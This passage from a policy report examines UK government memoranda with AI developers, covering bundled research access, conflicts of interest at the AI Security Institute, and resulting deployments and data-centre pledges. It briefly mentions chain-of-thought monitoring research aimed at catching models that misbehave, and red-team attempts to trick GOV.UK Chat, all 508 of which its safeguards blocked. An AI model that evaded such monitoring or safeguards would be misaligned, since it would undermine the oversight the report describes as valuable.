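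However, the saving from bundling is easy to exaggerate. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) notes that Tollison, Willett and Sebenius, who pioneered the idea of linking issues, also emphasised that it raises transaction costs. More clauses need approval from more people, and a dispute about data protection in a schools project can delay a clause on model testing.

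A more serious difficulty is that access came before the memoranda. The AI Security Institute's publications list has a pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet under November 2024 and one of OpenAI's o1 under December 2024. Isaac and Larter date Google DeepMind's testing partnership to November 2023. These companies evidently thought cooperation was worthwhile without a memorandum about public services, though some may have hoped for government business all along.

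Bundling could still have secured more access, or access that would last longer. Google DeepMind's "priority technical access" may be an example. Cohere fits this argument poorly, because the institute seems to have had no partnership with the company to build on, and bundling still secured only the weakest of the four clauses.

### Agreements that keep research separate

Several agreements cover research alone, and they are not obviously weaker than the bundled ones. This suggests that access does not depend on putting commercial plans in the same document.

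On 11 December 2025, the AI Security Institute announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, separate from the broad memorandum the department published with the company that day. The institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* (2025) lists shared access to data and ideas, joint publications and dedicated work between the two teams. Research subjects include AI's effect on the economy and monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for signs that it is doing something it should not. Isaac and Larter add research on models that follow instructions correctly but behave in ways that are bad for the user's wellbeing, and say the company will share its proprietary models.

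The agreement has its own text but is part of the same relationship. The institute calls it "an important part of DSIT's new broader partnership", and Isaac and Larter describe it in almost the same terms. The separate text does weaken the argument that bundling saves effort, since the two sides evidently thought it worth preparing two memoranda for the same day. It also gives the researchers their own document if the plans for Gemini fail.

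Microsoft's partnership with the AI Security Institute keeps security research more separate from public-service adoption and investment. The institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, posted on 5 May 2026, describes work on testing high-risk capabilities, checking whether safeguards work, and studying how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations. Neither that announcement nor Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) mentions public-service pilots or British investment. Microsoft also gives a reason for taking part that is unrelated to sales, which is that testing for national-security risks requires expertise that government institutes and the agencies around them "uniquely" hold.

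Microsoft's commercial terms with the British state are in a separate document from the research partnership and were agreed with a different body. The Government Commercial Agency's *Technology Memorandums of Understanding* describes a five-year purchasing arrangement with the company. According to the Crown Commercial Service's *Webinar* page, it runs from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2029 and gives eligible public bodies better terms on Microsoft products, which they must still buy through a proper procurement. This memorandum covers prices and discounts, and the government agreed it about eighteen months before the research partnership.

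The comparison is limited because Microsoft already sold to much of the public sector and had little to gain from a ministerial promise to explore adoption. A newer supplier might have refused to sign without one. Microsoft also has many reasons to stay on good terms with a large customer, so putting research and sales in separate documents does not rule out a link between them.

The United States made similar agreements at the same time. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* (2026) announced that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the institute's American counterpart, had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. They provide for testing models before release, which none of the four British memoranda covers. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and developers frequently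 hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

The announcement mentions neither data centres nor government use of the companies' products. So Google DeepMind promised model access to one government in a document about schools, laboratories and public services, and to another in an agreement about testing. For this company at least, access did not depend on a bundled agreement.

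The American center, however, also has ties to industrial policy. It belongs to the Commerce Department, serves as industry's main point of contact for testing, and renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the administration's AI plan. NIST lists understanding "the state of international AI competition" among the purposes of the agreements. A testing agreement can therefore leave out commercial terms even when the testing body has a commercial mission. The US government may also have so much influence over companies based on its territory that it does not need to offer them anything in writing, an advantage Britain lacks.

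### ElevenLabs

The voice-AI company ElevenLabs is harder to classify because its research agreement became part of a bundle within four months. The AI Security Institute's *Advancing AI voice security with ElevenLabs*, posted on 18 February 2026, announced joint research on how people respond to artificial voices. ElevenLabs described a three-year memorandum under which it would give the government its most advanced voice models for large controlled studies. Researchers would test whether people can tell a machine from a human in live conversation, and whether they disclose different things when they believe they are talking to a machine.

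Neither announcement includes a plan for public services to use the company's voices. Taken alone, the February agreement is good evidence that the institute can get models without a commercial clause. But ElevenLabs ended its announcement by mentioning ElevenLabs for Government, a product line for public bodies that it had launched the week before.

On 8 June the UK government published the broad memorandum with ElevenLabs, which "builds on the existing research partnership" and adds public services and skills. In it, the company also says it will keep investing in its British operations. ElevenLabs was more specific in its own announcement, saying it would move to a London headquarters three times the size of its old one and double its British staff to 200. It also said its work with the department would draw on ElevenLabs for Government.

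Perhaps the research went well and the two sides found other things to do together, or perhaps the company lent its models to the institute as a way into government. The company could easily have had both in mind, and the dates fit either account. Correspondence from before February would help to decide. The research agreement would start to look like the first part of a larger deal if officials were already discussing public services with the company by then, but not if those talks began in the spring.

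Whatever the motive, the June document is bundling, but it is less worrying because it is not the only written promise of research. The February memorandum should run until early 2029, so the institute has an agreed basis for its studies even if the department loses interest in artificial voices. The subjects also overlap closely. The department is exploring voice AI for people with poor sight or low literacy, while the institute studies whether listeners realise that they are hearing a machine. If the institute found that they often do not, the result would help the service's designers, though it would be inconvenient for its seller.

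### Canada and Australia

Canada has also signed a bundled memorandum with an AI company. Cohere announced memoranda with Canada and the UK together in June 2025, when its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, met both prime ministers in Ottawa. According to BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments* (2025), the Canadian agreement covered the use of AI in government, research with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and data centres. It combined more than Cohere's agreement with the UK did. The Canadian government had also already invested 240 million Canadian dollars in the company, and the data-centre commitment built on that investment.

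BetaKit also reported that Gomez was registered to lobby the federal government on several subjects, including providing AI expertise to the safety institute's team. This is better evidence of a single channel than anything in the British record, but it does not show that anyone traded one subject for another.

Two months later, Canada and Cohere signed a second memorandum, which BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses* (2025) calls non-binding. The Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025) describes its purpose as exploring where to deploy AI across the federal government, and one of the two ministers who signed it was responsible for procurement. Canada thus covered deployment in a separate document, as Britain had done for research with ElevenLabs, but only after signing the bundled agreement.

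Australia's memorandum with Anthropic, which the Australian Government (2026) signed on 1 April 2026, is closer to the British model. It covers exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute alongside Anthropic's Economic Index, the supply chain for AI infrastructure and help with AI adoption in the public service. It provides for technical exchanges on safety but does not mention access to models. Unlike Anthropic's British memorandum, it includes an undertaking by the company to align its Australian operations with the government's expectations for data centres.

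The Australian disclaimer also goes further on favouritism than any of the British ones, ruling out "any preferential treatment in Commonwealth procurement processes, grant programs, or regulatory decisions". None of the four British texts contains a comparable assurance about how the institute will assess a signatory's models.

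## What a conflict of interest is, and who could have one here

An official can have a conflict of interest and still make the right decisions. The usual definition goes back to the political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing in 1993 about doctors and medical researchers. Professional judgement is supposed to serve a *primary interest*, such as a patient's health. A *secondary interest* is something else the person stands to gain or protect, often money. A conflict exists when the circumstances tend to give the secondary interest undue influence over that judgement.

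The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and medicine, drew on Thompson's work but made the risk explicit. Where Thompson wrote that judgement "tends to be unduly influenced", they referred to circumstances that create "a risk" of undue influence. A doctor who owns shares in a drug company therefore has a conflict whenever its drug is an option, even if that drug is the best one available.

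The secondary interest is usually respectable in itself, such as a researcher's need for grants. Rules on conflicts concentrate on money largely because it is easier to measure than ambition or loyalty. Most of the possible conflicts around the memoranda do not involve anyone's private wealth, so they are also harder to measure.

Under a definition this loose, almost anyone could have a conflict. In an example from Thompson and his colleague Archon Fung, recounted by Harvard's Ash Center, officials barred an economist from working on student-loan policy because she had a student loan, like tens of millions of other Americans. Thompson and Fung argue that overzealous rules discredit sensible ones and deter capable people from public service. The philosopher Michael Davis, whose work the National Academies also consulted, narrows the definition by asking whether somebody relies on the person's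 judgement. A car dealer who praises his own cars has an interest but no conflict, because customers don't expect him to be impartial.

### Actual, potential and perceived conflicts

An official who owns shares in a company while scoring its bid has an actual conflict. If the company has not bid but might do so next year, the conflict is potential. An actual conflict exists whether or not the shares changed the score. If they did, that would be bias, which an accuser would need separate evidence to show.

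The Civil Service's *Procurement Act 2023* guidance for procurement officials defines a "perceived" conflict of interest as circumstances likely to make a reasonable person "wrongly believe" that a conflict exists. Although no conflict exists in such cases, officials still have to deal with the perception because suppliers and the public need to trust the process. Politicians use the term more broadly, for anything that looks bad.

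Conflicts can also be personal or organisational. A personal conflict comes from an individual's shares, job offers or family ties, and ends when they leave. An organisational conflict comes from the roles an organisation holds, so it would remain even if all the staff were replaced. The US regulation quoted in Inside Government Contracts' *A Tale of Two Impaired Objectivity Investigations* (2025) covers both people and companies that may be unable to give the government impartial advice "because of other activities or relationships".

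### Capture, dependence and trade-offs

Critics of the memoranda are sometimes concerned about *regulatory capture*, in which an agency gradually comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Capture is a pattern in an agency's decisions, whereas a conflict of interest arises from the agency's position and exists before it decides anything. An agency can be captured without having a conflict, for example if its staff trained alongside the industry's engineers and share their outlook. The AI Security Institute is not a regulator, but a body that only gives advice could also gradually come to serve an industry.

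*Access dependence* is the position of an assessor that can examine a product only while its maker agrees. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. A company can do this whether or not the government hopes to buy anything from it. Access dependence limits what an assessor can find out, while a conflict of interest can bias how it judges what it has found. Dependence can also affect judgement, because an assessor that is afraid of losing access to the next model has a reason to go easy on the current one. The institute would have had that reason even if the government had never considered using Claude.

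Ordinary trade-offs differ from conflicts of interest. A department responsible for both growth and security must constantly weigh one against the other, and ministers who accept some risk in return for a better public service are doing their job. A conflict of interest arises when people who must answer a factual question, such as whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen, have a stake in the answer. If the institute honestly reports that a model has weak safeguards and ministers adopt it anyway, their decision may be poor, but the assessment has worked as intended.

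### The American categories

US procurement law has the most developed vocabulary for organisational conflicts. It deals with contractors, because the usual worry is that a company advising the government has other business at stake. Under the two principles underlying the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.5* (2026), officials should prevent conflicting roles that might bias a contractor's judgement and prevent unfair competitive advantage.

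Three types of conflict fall under these principles. A law firm's note, Steptoe's *FAR Council Issues Proposed OCI FAR Rule*, traces them to a 1995 decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional body that hears complaints from losing bidders. Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), a rule proposed by three American agencies, defined them roughly as follows:

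- *Unequal access to information*: a company has had information from the government that its competitors lack and that could help it win a contract.
- *Biased ground rules*: a company working on one government contract has influenced the requirements or the scoring for another. In one of the regulation's examples, a company writes the specifications for a computer system and must then stay out of the first competition to supply the equipment.
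- *Impaired objectivity*: a company has a financial or other reason to give the government less than impartial advice. A contractor that helps an agency process licence applications, for instance, should not also be a consultant to the applicants.

These definitions never became part of the regulation. According to Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, the later rewrite of the rules left them out, with a promise of a policy later, so the categories still rest mainly on case law. The proposal is still useful for its warnings against seeing conflicts everywhere. Under it, the "natural advantage" of a company that has worked for the government before was not considered unfair, and officials were meant to rely on hard facts, not innuendo.

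Impaired objectivity is the type of conflict relevant to model testing. GAO upheld a complaint from a company called Solutions71 because the winning bidder had a corporate affiliate whose own contract would require it to review the bidder's work. The agency had not properly considered whether the affiliate could be objective. The British situation is similar, except that the reviewer and the interested party are both part of the government.

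American officials normally deal with a significant organisational conflict by restricting which later contracts the company may win. Another remedy is a firewall, which keeps people and files apart, but it works better for some types of conflict than for others. Inside Government Contracts describes a case in which GAO observed that an agency's firewall seemed to address unequal access to information, although the complaint was about impaired objectivity. A firewall can keep a competitor's prices from staff who shouldn't see them, but it doesn't remove the organisation's stake in the outcome, which people on both sides of the firewall may know about.

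American officials may also accept a conflict. GAO's *Goldbelt Nighthawk, LLC* (2026) concerned a $36.6 million order for computer services at the Bureau of Indian Affairs. A losing bidder complained that the winner had already been helping the bureau plan its technology. After a GAO lawyer raised concerns about how the bureau had investigated this, its head of contracting signed a waiver within a week. GAO then dismissed that part of the complaint without deciding whether there had been a conflict, because the waiver was in writing, described the possible conflict and came from an official authorised to sign it. A waiver gives rivals little protection, but it makes a named official responsible for the decision.

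### The British procurement rules

Britain's equivalent duties are in Part 5 of the Procurement Act 2023. They apply to a "covered procurement", roughly a public purchase that is large enough to fall under the Act and not exempt. The duties came into force on 24 February 2025, eleven days after Anthropic signed its memorandum, but they would not have applied anyway, because signing a memorandum is not a purchase.

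Officials running a covered procurement must take all reasonable steps to identify actual and potential conflicts of interest. They must consider anyone acting for the buyer and any minister involved. Anyone who influences the decision counts as acting in it. The interest can be personal, professional or financial, and it can be indirect.

The buyer must then take all reasonable steps to stop a conflict from giving any supplier an unfair advantage or disadvantage. Under section 82 of the *Procurement Act 2023*, the buyer must exclude a supplier that has an unfair advantage nobody can remove, or that refuses to take the steps the buyer considers necessary. Section 83 requires the buyer to prepare a conflicts assessment before publishing a tender notice, listing the conflicts it has found and what it is doing about them. If the buyer expects a reasonable person to suspect a conflict that does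 not exist, it must also record how it will show that it doesn't.

A department that holds a competition for an AI assistant will have to follow these duties, but it is doubtful that they cover its preference for a company it has publicly agreed to work with. The Welsh Government's *Procurement Act 2023 guidance* (2024) describes a conflict as one between the interests of a person acting in a procurement and those of the procurement itself, and the English guidance warns about "external or private interests". A lawyer could argue that a minister who has staked his reputation on a partnership has a professional interest in its success. But the partnership is also government policy, which officials are supposed to carry out. The three sections do not mention organisational conflicts.

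### The clause in the Google DeepMind memorandum

The term does appear in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025). The two sides state, only about "any future procurements", that they have "no intent" to undertake activities that "could give rise to an organisational conflict of interest". Google's lawyers may have suggested the phrase, since it is standard in American contracting and absent from the British conflict duties.

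The clause addresses a risk that the memorandum itself creates. Google DeepMind "may offer engineering expertise" to departments and to the Incubator for AI. If the company's engineers helped a department design an assistant for caseworkers, and the department then invited bids to build it, Google would have unequal access to information, because it would know things about the department's data and budget that its rivals did not. The requirements might also suit Gemini unusually well, because people who work with Gemini helped to write them. That would be a case of biased ground rules, even if nobody intended it.

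A statement about intent is weak protection because conflicts come from circumstances, and most people who have one never intended to. The clause would have been stronger if it had named the activities to avoid or barred the company from bidding for work its engineers had helped to specify, but it does neither.

The clause does not cover model assessment, because it applies only to conflicts related to procurement, and nobody is buying anything when the institute tests a Gemini model before release. The department's hopes for Gemini could in principle affect which tests the institute runs, how it words the results or whether it publishes them, without either party breaching the clause. The accompanying promise that Google DeepMind will get no advantage is just as narrow, as it covers only "competitive processes".

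Both the clause and the Act's conflict duties could apply to the institute's researchers if a department choosing between AI products asked the institute for advice, because the researchers would then be influencing a purchase. Neither would apply to safety testing that the same researchers had done earlier on the same model.

### Applying the definitions

The department is the clearest candidate for an organisational conflict of interest, because it housed the institute while promoting the companies. A damaging finding about Claude would have made it harder to defend offering Claude to citizens. The conflict comes from promoting a product while also supplying a judgement of it that others take to be impartial, rather than from wanting both safety and adoption, which is only a trade-off. How serious the risk was depends on how much influence the promoters had over the testers.

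The institute exists to produce accurate findings and has nothing to sell, but it has secondary interests in its budget, which came through its parent department, and in continued access to models. Joint research adds a milder interest, because people who write papers together generally want to stay on good terms. The memoranda did not create the need for access, but they somewhat strengthen the other two interests by giving the department more reason to want the relationships with the companies to go well and by providing for more joint work.

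Peter Kyle and Liz Kendall, the secretaries of state who signed for the department, had political reputations at stake, but nothing in the memoranda gives either of them a private benefit. If political credit were enough for a conflict, no minister could oversee a programme they had launched. The secretary of state's position was less ordinary, however, in that the same person championed the partnerships and had authority over the institute that might find fault with the partners.

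The likely conflicts for the institute's researchers are personal. Some of its senior staff came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A former job is a fairly weak secondary interest on its own, but unsold shares in the old employer or an offer to go back would be a strong one. The well-known remedy is for the researcher to declare the interest and a colleague to run the test. These conflicts would arise even without a memorandum, and separating the institute from the department would not remove them.

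Under Davis's test, a company that wants to sell its models has a conflict of interest when the government relies on it for impartial advice about them. Wanting to sell them is not enough, because people do not normally rely on a vendor for such advice about its own product. Several clauses in the memoranda come close to this kind of reliance. Anthropic supplies data that officials would use to judge AI's economic effects, and Cohere may help to inform defence policy on AI. The clearest case is a developer that tests its own model and gives the results to the institute.

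### Rishi Sunak and Matt Clifford

Personal conflicts get far more attention than organisational ones, and British officials have firmer procedures for them. Two well-known cases involve Anthropic.

In September 2025, Rishi Sunak, who had announced the institute as prime minister, asked the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) for advice on becoming a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic. ACOBA, which then vetted former ministers' jobs, found no sign that the job was a reward for anything he had done in office (*Business Appointment Application*, 2025). He had met Anthropic only at a group discussion in May 2023 and possibly at large events. The company's memorandum with the government came after he had left office, and he planned to give his pay to a charity that he and his wife had founded.

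ACOBA still saw two risks, and donating the money addressed neither. Sunak might know things that would help Anthropic, though his information was ageing after 14 months and a change of government. He could also give the company, or appear to give it, unfair access to ministers while the government was deciding how to regulate AI.

The committee therefore set conditions. Sunak could never use privileged information from his time in office. Until July 2026, two years after he left office, he could not lobby the government for Anthropic, start any contact with the government on the company's behalf, or advise on bids for government work. He could advise Anthropic only on strategy, economics and geopolitics. Anthropic confirmed in writing that other staff would deal with the British government.

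The second case went less smoothly. Matt Clifford, who wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research. On 2 September 2026, it became public that Anthropic had appointed him to run its dealings with governments outside North America. He planned to remain ARIA's chair. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* cited a report that ARIA held a commercial licence with Anthropic, which would mean that the chair of a public body was going to work for one of its suppliers.

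In its defence, Anthropic said that Clifford would withdraw from anything involving the company and that ARIA's executives made the spending decisions, according to *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict* (Figueiredo, 2026). Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, was unconvinced. In her letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026), she told the AI minister that the arrangement created "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment officials had made, how they would protect commercially valuable information, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by recusal (standing aside from certain decisions).

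Clifford decided on 6 September to resign and announced it the next day, saying that he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work. Nobody had accused him of doing anything improper. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported that Onwurah thought questions remained. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, shared that view in the committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026). He asked the government to publish its assessments and explain whether it had considered how the arrangement would look.

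The science minister, McDonald (2026), replied to Onwurah on 18 September. Officials had known about the job since 31 July. In August they agreed that Clifford would stand aside from decisions that could benefit Anthropic and would not use ARIA's information to help it. The department's most senior official approved this. McDonald referred to "actual or perceived conflicts" but did not say which kind he thought Clifford had.

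Clifford was to stay as interim chair until 6 November under tighter rules. He had to withdraw from any decision that might disproportionately benefit Anthropic, even indirectly by affecting the wider AI sector. ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. ARIA also could not agree any partnership with Anthropic while he remained, which went beyond recusal because it restricted the whole agency and not just its chair.

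Recusal suits a case like Clifford's because someone else can take the decision. Recusal would have been much harder for DSIT, which had signed the partnerships and also ran the institute. McDonald ordered a review of how his new department handles conflicts, but he did not answer Onwurah's question about when recusal is not enough.

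## What happened to deployment and investment

Two notable deployments followed the memoranda: a pilot of an Anthropic assistant for GOV.UK and a rollout of ChatGPT in the Ministry of Justice. The biggest investment plan connected with the memoranda, OpenAI's Stargate UK data-centre project, has been on hold since April 2026.

Ministers have been vague about what the companies are supposed to deliver. In March 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the department had agreed "specific, measurable deliverables" with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In his Hansard reply, Narayan referred to the published texts and gave examples of work under way, but named no deliverables.

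Commitments, contracts and spending are easily confused. A company that announces a data centre has made a commitment, which it can drop. A signed contract is harder to drop, but its published value is the amount the buyer expects to pay, which may differ from what it eventually spends.

| Project | Commitment | Contract | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK assistant (Anthropic) | Build and pilot an assistant for job seekers | Anthropic selected after a tender; no award notice by March 2026 | Estimated value £0 |
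| ChatGPT in the Ministry of Justice (OpenAI) | Access for 2,500 staff | Possibly a licence contract with the reseller CDW | £6,753,400 over two years, if that is the right contract |
| Stargate UK (OpenAI) | "Explore" using up to 8,000 chips | A partnership with NVIDIA and Nscale, not a government purchase | Paused before any building began at the main site |
| Automated laboratory (Google DeepMind) | Open in 2026 | Not a government purchase | No government money under the memorandum |

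### Claude on GOV.UK

Two GOV.UK services use Claude, but Anthropic is helping to build only one of them. The other, GOV.UK Chat, answers questions using guidance on the government's website. Baroness Lloyd said in a written answer (Parallel Parliament, *Electronic Government*, 2025) that civil servants at the Government Digital Service were developing Chat entirely themselves. They had first tested OpenAI's models and were evaluating Claude at the time. By January 2026 Chat ran on Claude, according to PublicTechnology's *Government brings in Anthropic and Meta to support service transformation* (2026).

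More than 10,000 people tried GOV.UK Chat in two public pilots. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reported that the accuracy of its answers had risen from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, and that its safeguards had stopped all 508 attempts to trick it into a harmful or inappropriate answer. In a survey, 73% of app users found Chat useful, but this figure is less reliable because the survey seems to have had only 45 respondents.

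OpenAI signed a memorandum in July 2025, but this evidently did not keep its models in the product. GDS's lead product manager said that the team had tested several models, including open-source ones, and had chosen the most accurate one that was fast enough. He gave no scores for the other models. The choice is also weak evidence about companies without a memorandum, because the team chose a model from another signatory over OpenAI's.

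The assistant that Anthropic is helping to build is meant to guide people through finding work. It is an *agent*, a system that can take steps for a user as well as answer questions. This is close to the aim of the UK government's memorandum with Anthropic, which was to improve how citizens access public information and services online.

Forty days after signing that memorandum, DSIT invited AI companies to a webinar about the project. Its notice, *National AI Tender for frontier AI companies* (2025), followed Clifford's "scan, pilot, scale" approach. Officials had completed the scan stage and planned to pilot agents in 2025/26 that would help people aged 16 to 34 with education, apprenticeships and careers. If the pilot went well, they would offer a national service in 2026/27.

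On 18 August 2025, DSIT issued a tender, *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025), for help with an assistant for people entering or re-entering work. Companies had just under 25 days to bid, and officials would choose on technical merit, using criteria in the tender pack. The contract would run for a year from 1 October 2025, with a possible extension to April 2027. techUK's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion Procurement* (2025) described the tender to the industry as the first "National AI Tender" and a chance to change how more than 15 million citizens deal with government.

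The department estimated the contract's value at £0. The figure could be a placeholder, since officials had also entered £0 in the March notice, when they were not yet buying anything. But they ran the competition under a procedure for purchases below the legal threshold, which was then about £140,000 for services bought by central government. They evidently expected to pay little or nothing.

In March 2026 DSIT's online record of the procurement still contained the two notices but no award. Ian Murray (2026), the minister for digital government, said in a written answer that departments publish contracts worth more than £12,000 under the new Procurement Act. The lack of a published award would therefore be consistent with a free pilot. If Anthropic did work for free, it was presumably hoping for a much larger contract at the national stage.

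The government announced Anthropic's selection on 27 January 2026. In *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*, it said that the assistant would be optional and that it expected a pilot "later this year". Seven weeks later, Murray told Parliament that the pilot was under way and would be "concluding soon". Asked how the pilot was affecting user satisfaction, calls to government helplines and the accuracy of information, Murray gave no figures but said that the final report would consider accuracy and value. GDS does not appear to have published the pilot's findings.

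Moving from a pilot to a national service may take longer than the original timetable allowed. GDS's *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026), which reviewed a different set of government AI projects, found that scaling up pilots was slow and used a lot of resources. Teams struggled to show value early and to get through procurement. GDS said the government would now concentrate on fewer, larger projects, which could favour a national assistant if the pilot's results were good.

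Neither Anthropic nor the government said at the launch that the AI Security Institute had tested the assistant. Anthropic wrote that the institute tests its models, and that the safeguards they develop together inform how public bodies use Claude. That work is useful, but testing the model can miss faults in the product built on it. The assistant remembers earlier conversations and directs people to particular services, so it could send a job seeker to a course they are not eligible for. A test of Claude's ability to help with a cyber-attack would not reveal that fault. GDS is better placed to look for such faults, though it also wants the project to succeed.

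### ChatGPT in the Ministry of Justice

In July 2025, besides the Humphrey tools, OpenAI pointed to a chatbot that officials had already built with its technology to help small businesses find advice on GOV.UK.

The main new deployment came in October 2025, when OpenAI and the Ministry of Justice announced that the ministry's civil servants would use ChatGPT. ITPro's *OpenAI announces UK data residency plans* put the number at 2,500. The decision followed a pilot in which staff saved time on writing, legal work, research and document analysis. OpenAI also let business customers keep their data in the UK.

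OpenAI and the UK government both linked the deal to their wider partnership. OpenAI's *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI* presented the deal as building on the memorandum. In the government's press release, David Lammy, the Lord Chancellor, said the partnership put Britain "firmly in the driving seat of the global tech revolution".

The price of the ChatGPT rollout is unclear. The Ministry of Justice (2025) published a contract with CDW, a technology reseller, for a "Foundational AI Tool Licence" worth £6,753,400 from October 2025 to September 2027. The dates fit the rollout, but the contract description does not name the tool. Spread over 2,500 people, that is about £113 each per month, well above the usual cost of a ChatGPT subscription. The contract may cover more staff, several products or something else.

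The ministry awarded the contract through a framework, which lets departments buy from suppliers that have already agreed terms with the government, without a new open tender. The published award went to CDW, so if this was the ChatGPT purchase, a search of the contract records for OpenAI would miss it.

UKTN later reported that the technology department had run no trials under the OpenAI memorandum. Both accounts can be true, because the Ministry of Justice is a separate department and did not sign the memorandum. Narayan still cited the ministry's work with OpenAI as an example of delivery. He described it as supporting businesses with AI innovation, although the work involved giving ChatGPT to civil servants.

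### Stargate UK

OpenAI announced Stargate UK on 16 September 2025, during President Trump's state visit, with NVIDIA and Nscale, a British provider of data-centre capacity, as partners. OpenAI noted that the project followed its memorandum with the government. This is the clearest case of a signatory connecting a large investment plan with its memorandum.

OpenAI committed to very little. In *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025), it said it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, in the first quarter of 2026, and that the number might later rise to 31,000. This meant OpenAI was considering buying computing capacity from Nscale's expanded data centres. One site would be Cobalt Park, near Newcastle, in the new North East AI Growth Zone. The chips would serve users who needed their computing done in Britain, such as public services and banks.

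OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quoted the company as saying it would proceed when "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. The article also reported that OpenAI was reining in its spending plans before selling shares to the public.

The complaint about energy was reasonable, since industrial electricity cost about four times as much in Britain as in the United States. But the project had made little progress anyway. The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026) summarised a Guardian investigation, which found that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key site before the announcement. At Cobalt Park, nobody had applied for planning permission or started to build. By early December 2026, OpenAI had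 apparently neither restarted nor formally cancelled the project.

None of this breached the memorandum, under which OpenAI might explore taking part in a Growth Zone. OpenAI explored the idea and decided not to go ahead for now.

The supercomputer that Nscale planned at Loughton in Essex was part of a Microsoft plan separate from Stargate UK, although accounts of Stargate UK sometimes include it (Fortune, 2025). A Guardian reporter who visited the site in March 2026 found a working scaffolding yard. In October Microsoft confirmed that it had pulled out of a British data-centre deal with Nscale (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Nscale has expanded elsewhere, investing €695 million in Portugal to supply chips to a Microsoft campus. In Britain it was still going ahead with a much smaller project with BT and NVIDIA.

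### The US–UK pact and the investment totals

Stargate UK was one of many announcements around the US–UK Tech Prosperity Deal. American companies pledged £31 billion during the state visit. Microsoft, which had signed none of the four memoranda, pledged £22 billion of that over four years.

In December 2025 the UK government said that the pact had helped to secure more than £24.25 billion of private investment in November alone. The figure appears at the end of the press release about the Google DeepMind memorandum, but the government credited the pact, so the investment should not be attributed to the memoranda. The government said only that companies had "committed" the money. It is unclear whether the November figure includes any of the September pledges, so the two sums should not be added together.

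The Guardian's findings are a reason to be careful with all such totals. A government press release had described a £1.9 billion investment contract with Nscale, but nobody had signed one. The department admitted that it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments", and its totals relied on companies' own reports. A minister could therefore announce billions in investment without anyone in government checking whether a company owned the land.

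### Google DeepMind and Cohere

Google DeepMind signed last, so it has had the least time to carry out its memorandum. In March 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the company's automated laboratory was still due to open that year.

The plans for Gemini for Government and the curriculum version of Gemini were more tentative, and nobody announced a purchase of either when the memorandum came out. By June 2026 GDS was reporting work on a national AI tutoring programme that sounds similar to the curriculum project. But GDS said the programme came from the government's own AI Exemplars and did not name a supplier, so its report does not show that Google's version had reached schools.

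In the summer of 2025, several months before the memorandum with Google DeepMind, Google agreed to help modernise old government IT systems. Any later sale of Google's cloud services could result entirely from that agreement rather than from the memorandum.

Ministers have volunteered little about Cohere. In his March 2026 answer, Narayan said that many of the companies with memoranda were expanding in Britain, but his examples were OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The parliamentary question about measurable deliverables did not cover Cohere. The firmest promise in Cohere's memorandum was that government fellows would receive its latest models, and neither answer shows whether they did. That should be simple to check, but Cohere's discussions with the government on defence would be much harder to trace.

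### How early contact helps a supplier

The memoranda state that they leave procurement decisions open, which is legally correct, and GDS's change of model for GOV.UK Chat shows that a signatory can lose work. But a company can gain a lot from knowing a buyer early, even if nobody breaks a rule.

*Preliminary market engagement* is contact between a public buyer and possible suppliers before a tender. Officials ask what the technology can do, what it might cost and what terms companies would accept. Without these conversations, they may ask for something impossible or out of date, particularly when buying AI.

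Suppose a department meets one AI company every fortnight for six months. The company learns that officials worry most about users who get stuck and need a human adviser, so it builds a prototype that transfers those users smoothly. The officials like this feature and add it to their requirements. When the tender opens, a rival with an equally good model has 25 days to design a feature it did not know the officials wanted. The first company wins, even though the officials score both bids honestly.

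Under sections 16 and 17 of the Procurement Act 2023, buyers may consult suppliers before a tender, even about requirements and award criteria. They must take steps to ensure that participants do not gain an unfair advantage and that the talks do not otherwise distort competition. If a supplier's unfair advantage cannot be removed, the buyer must exclude that supplier, as with conflicts of interest. The buyer must also publish a notice of the engagement before the tender notice, or explain in the tender notice why it did not.

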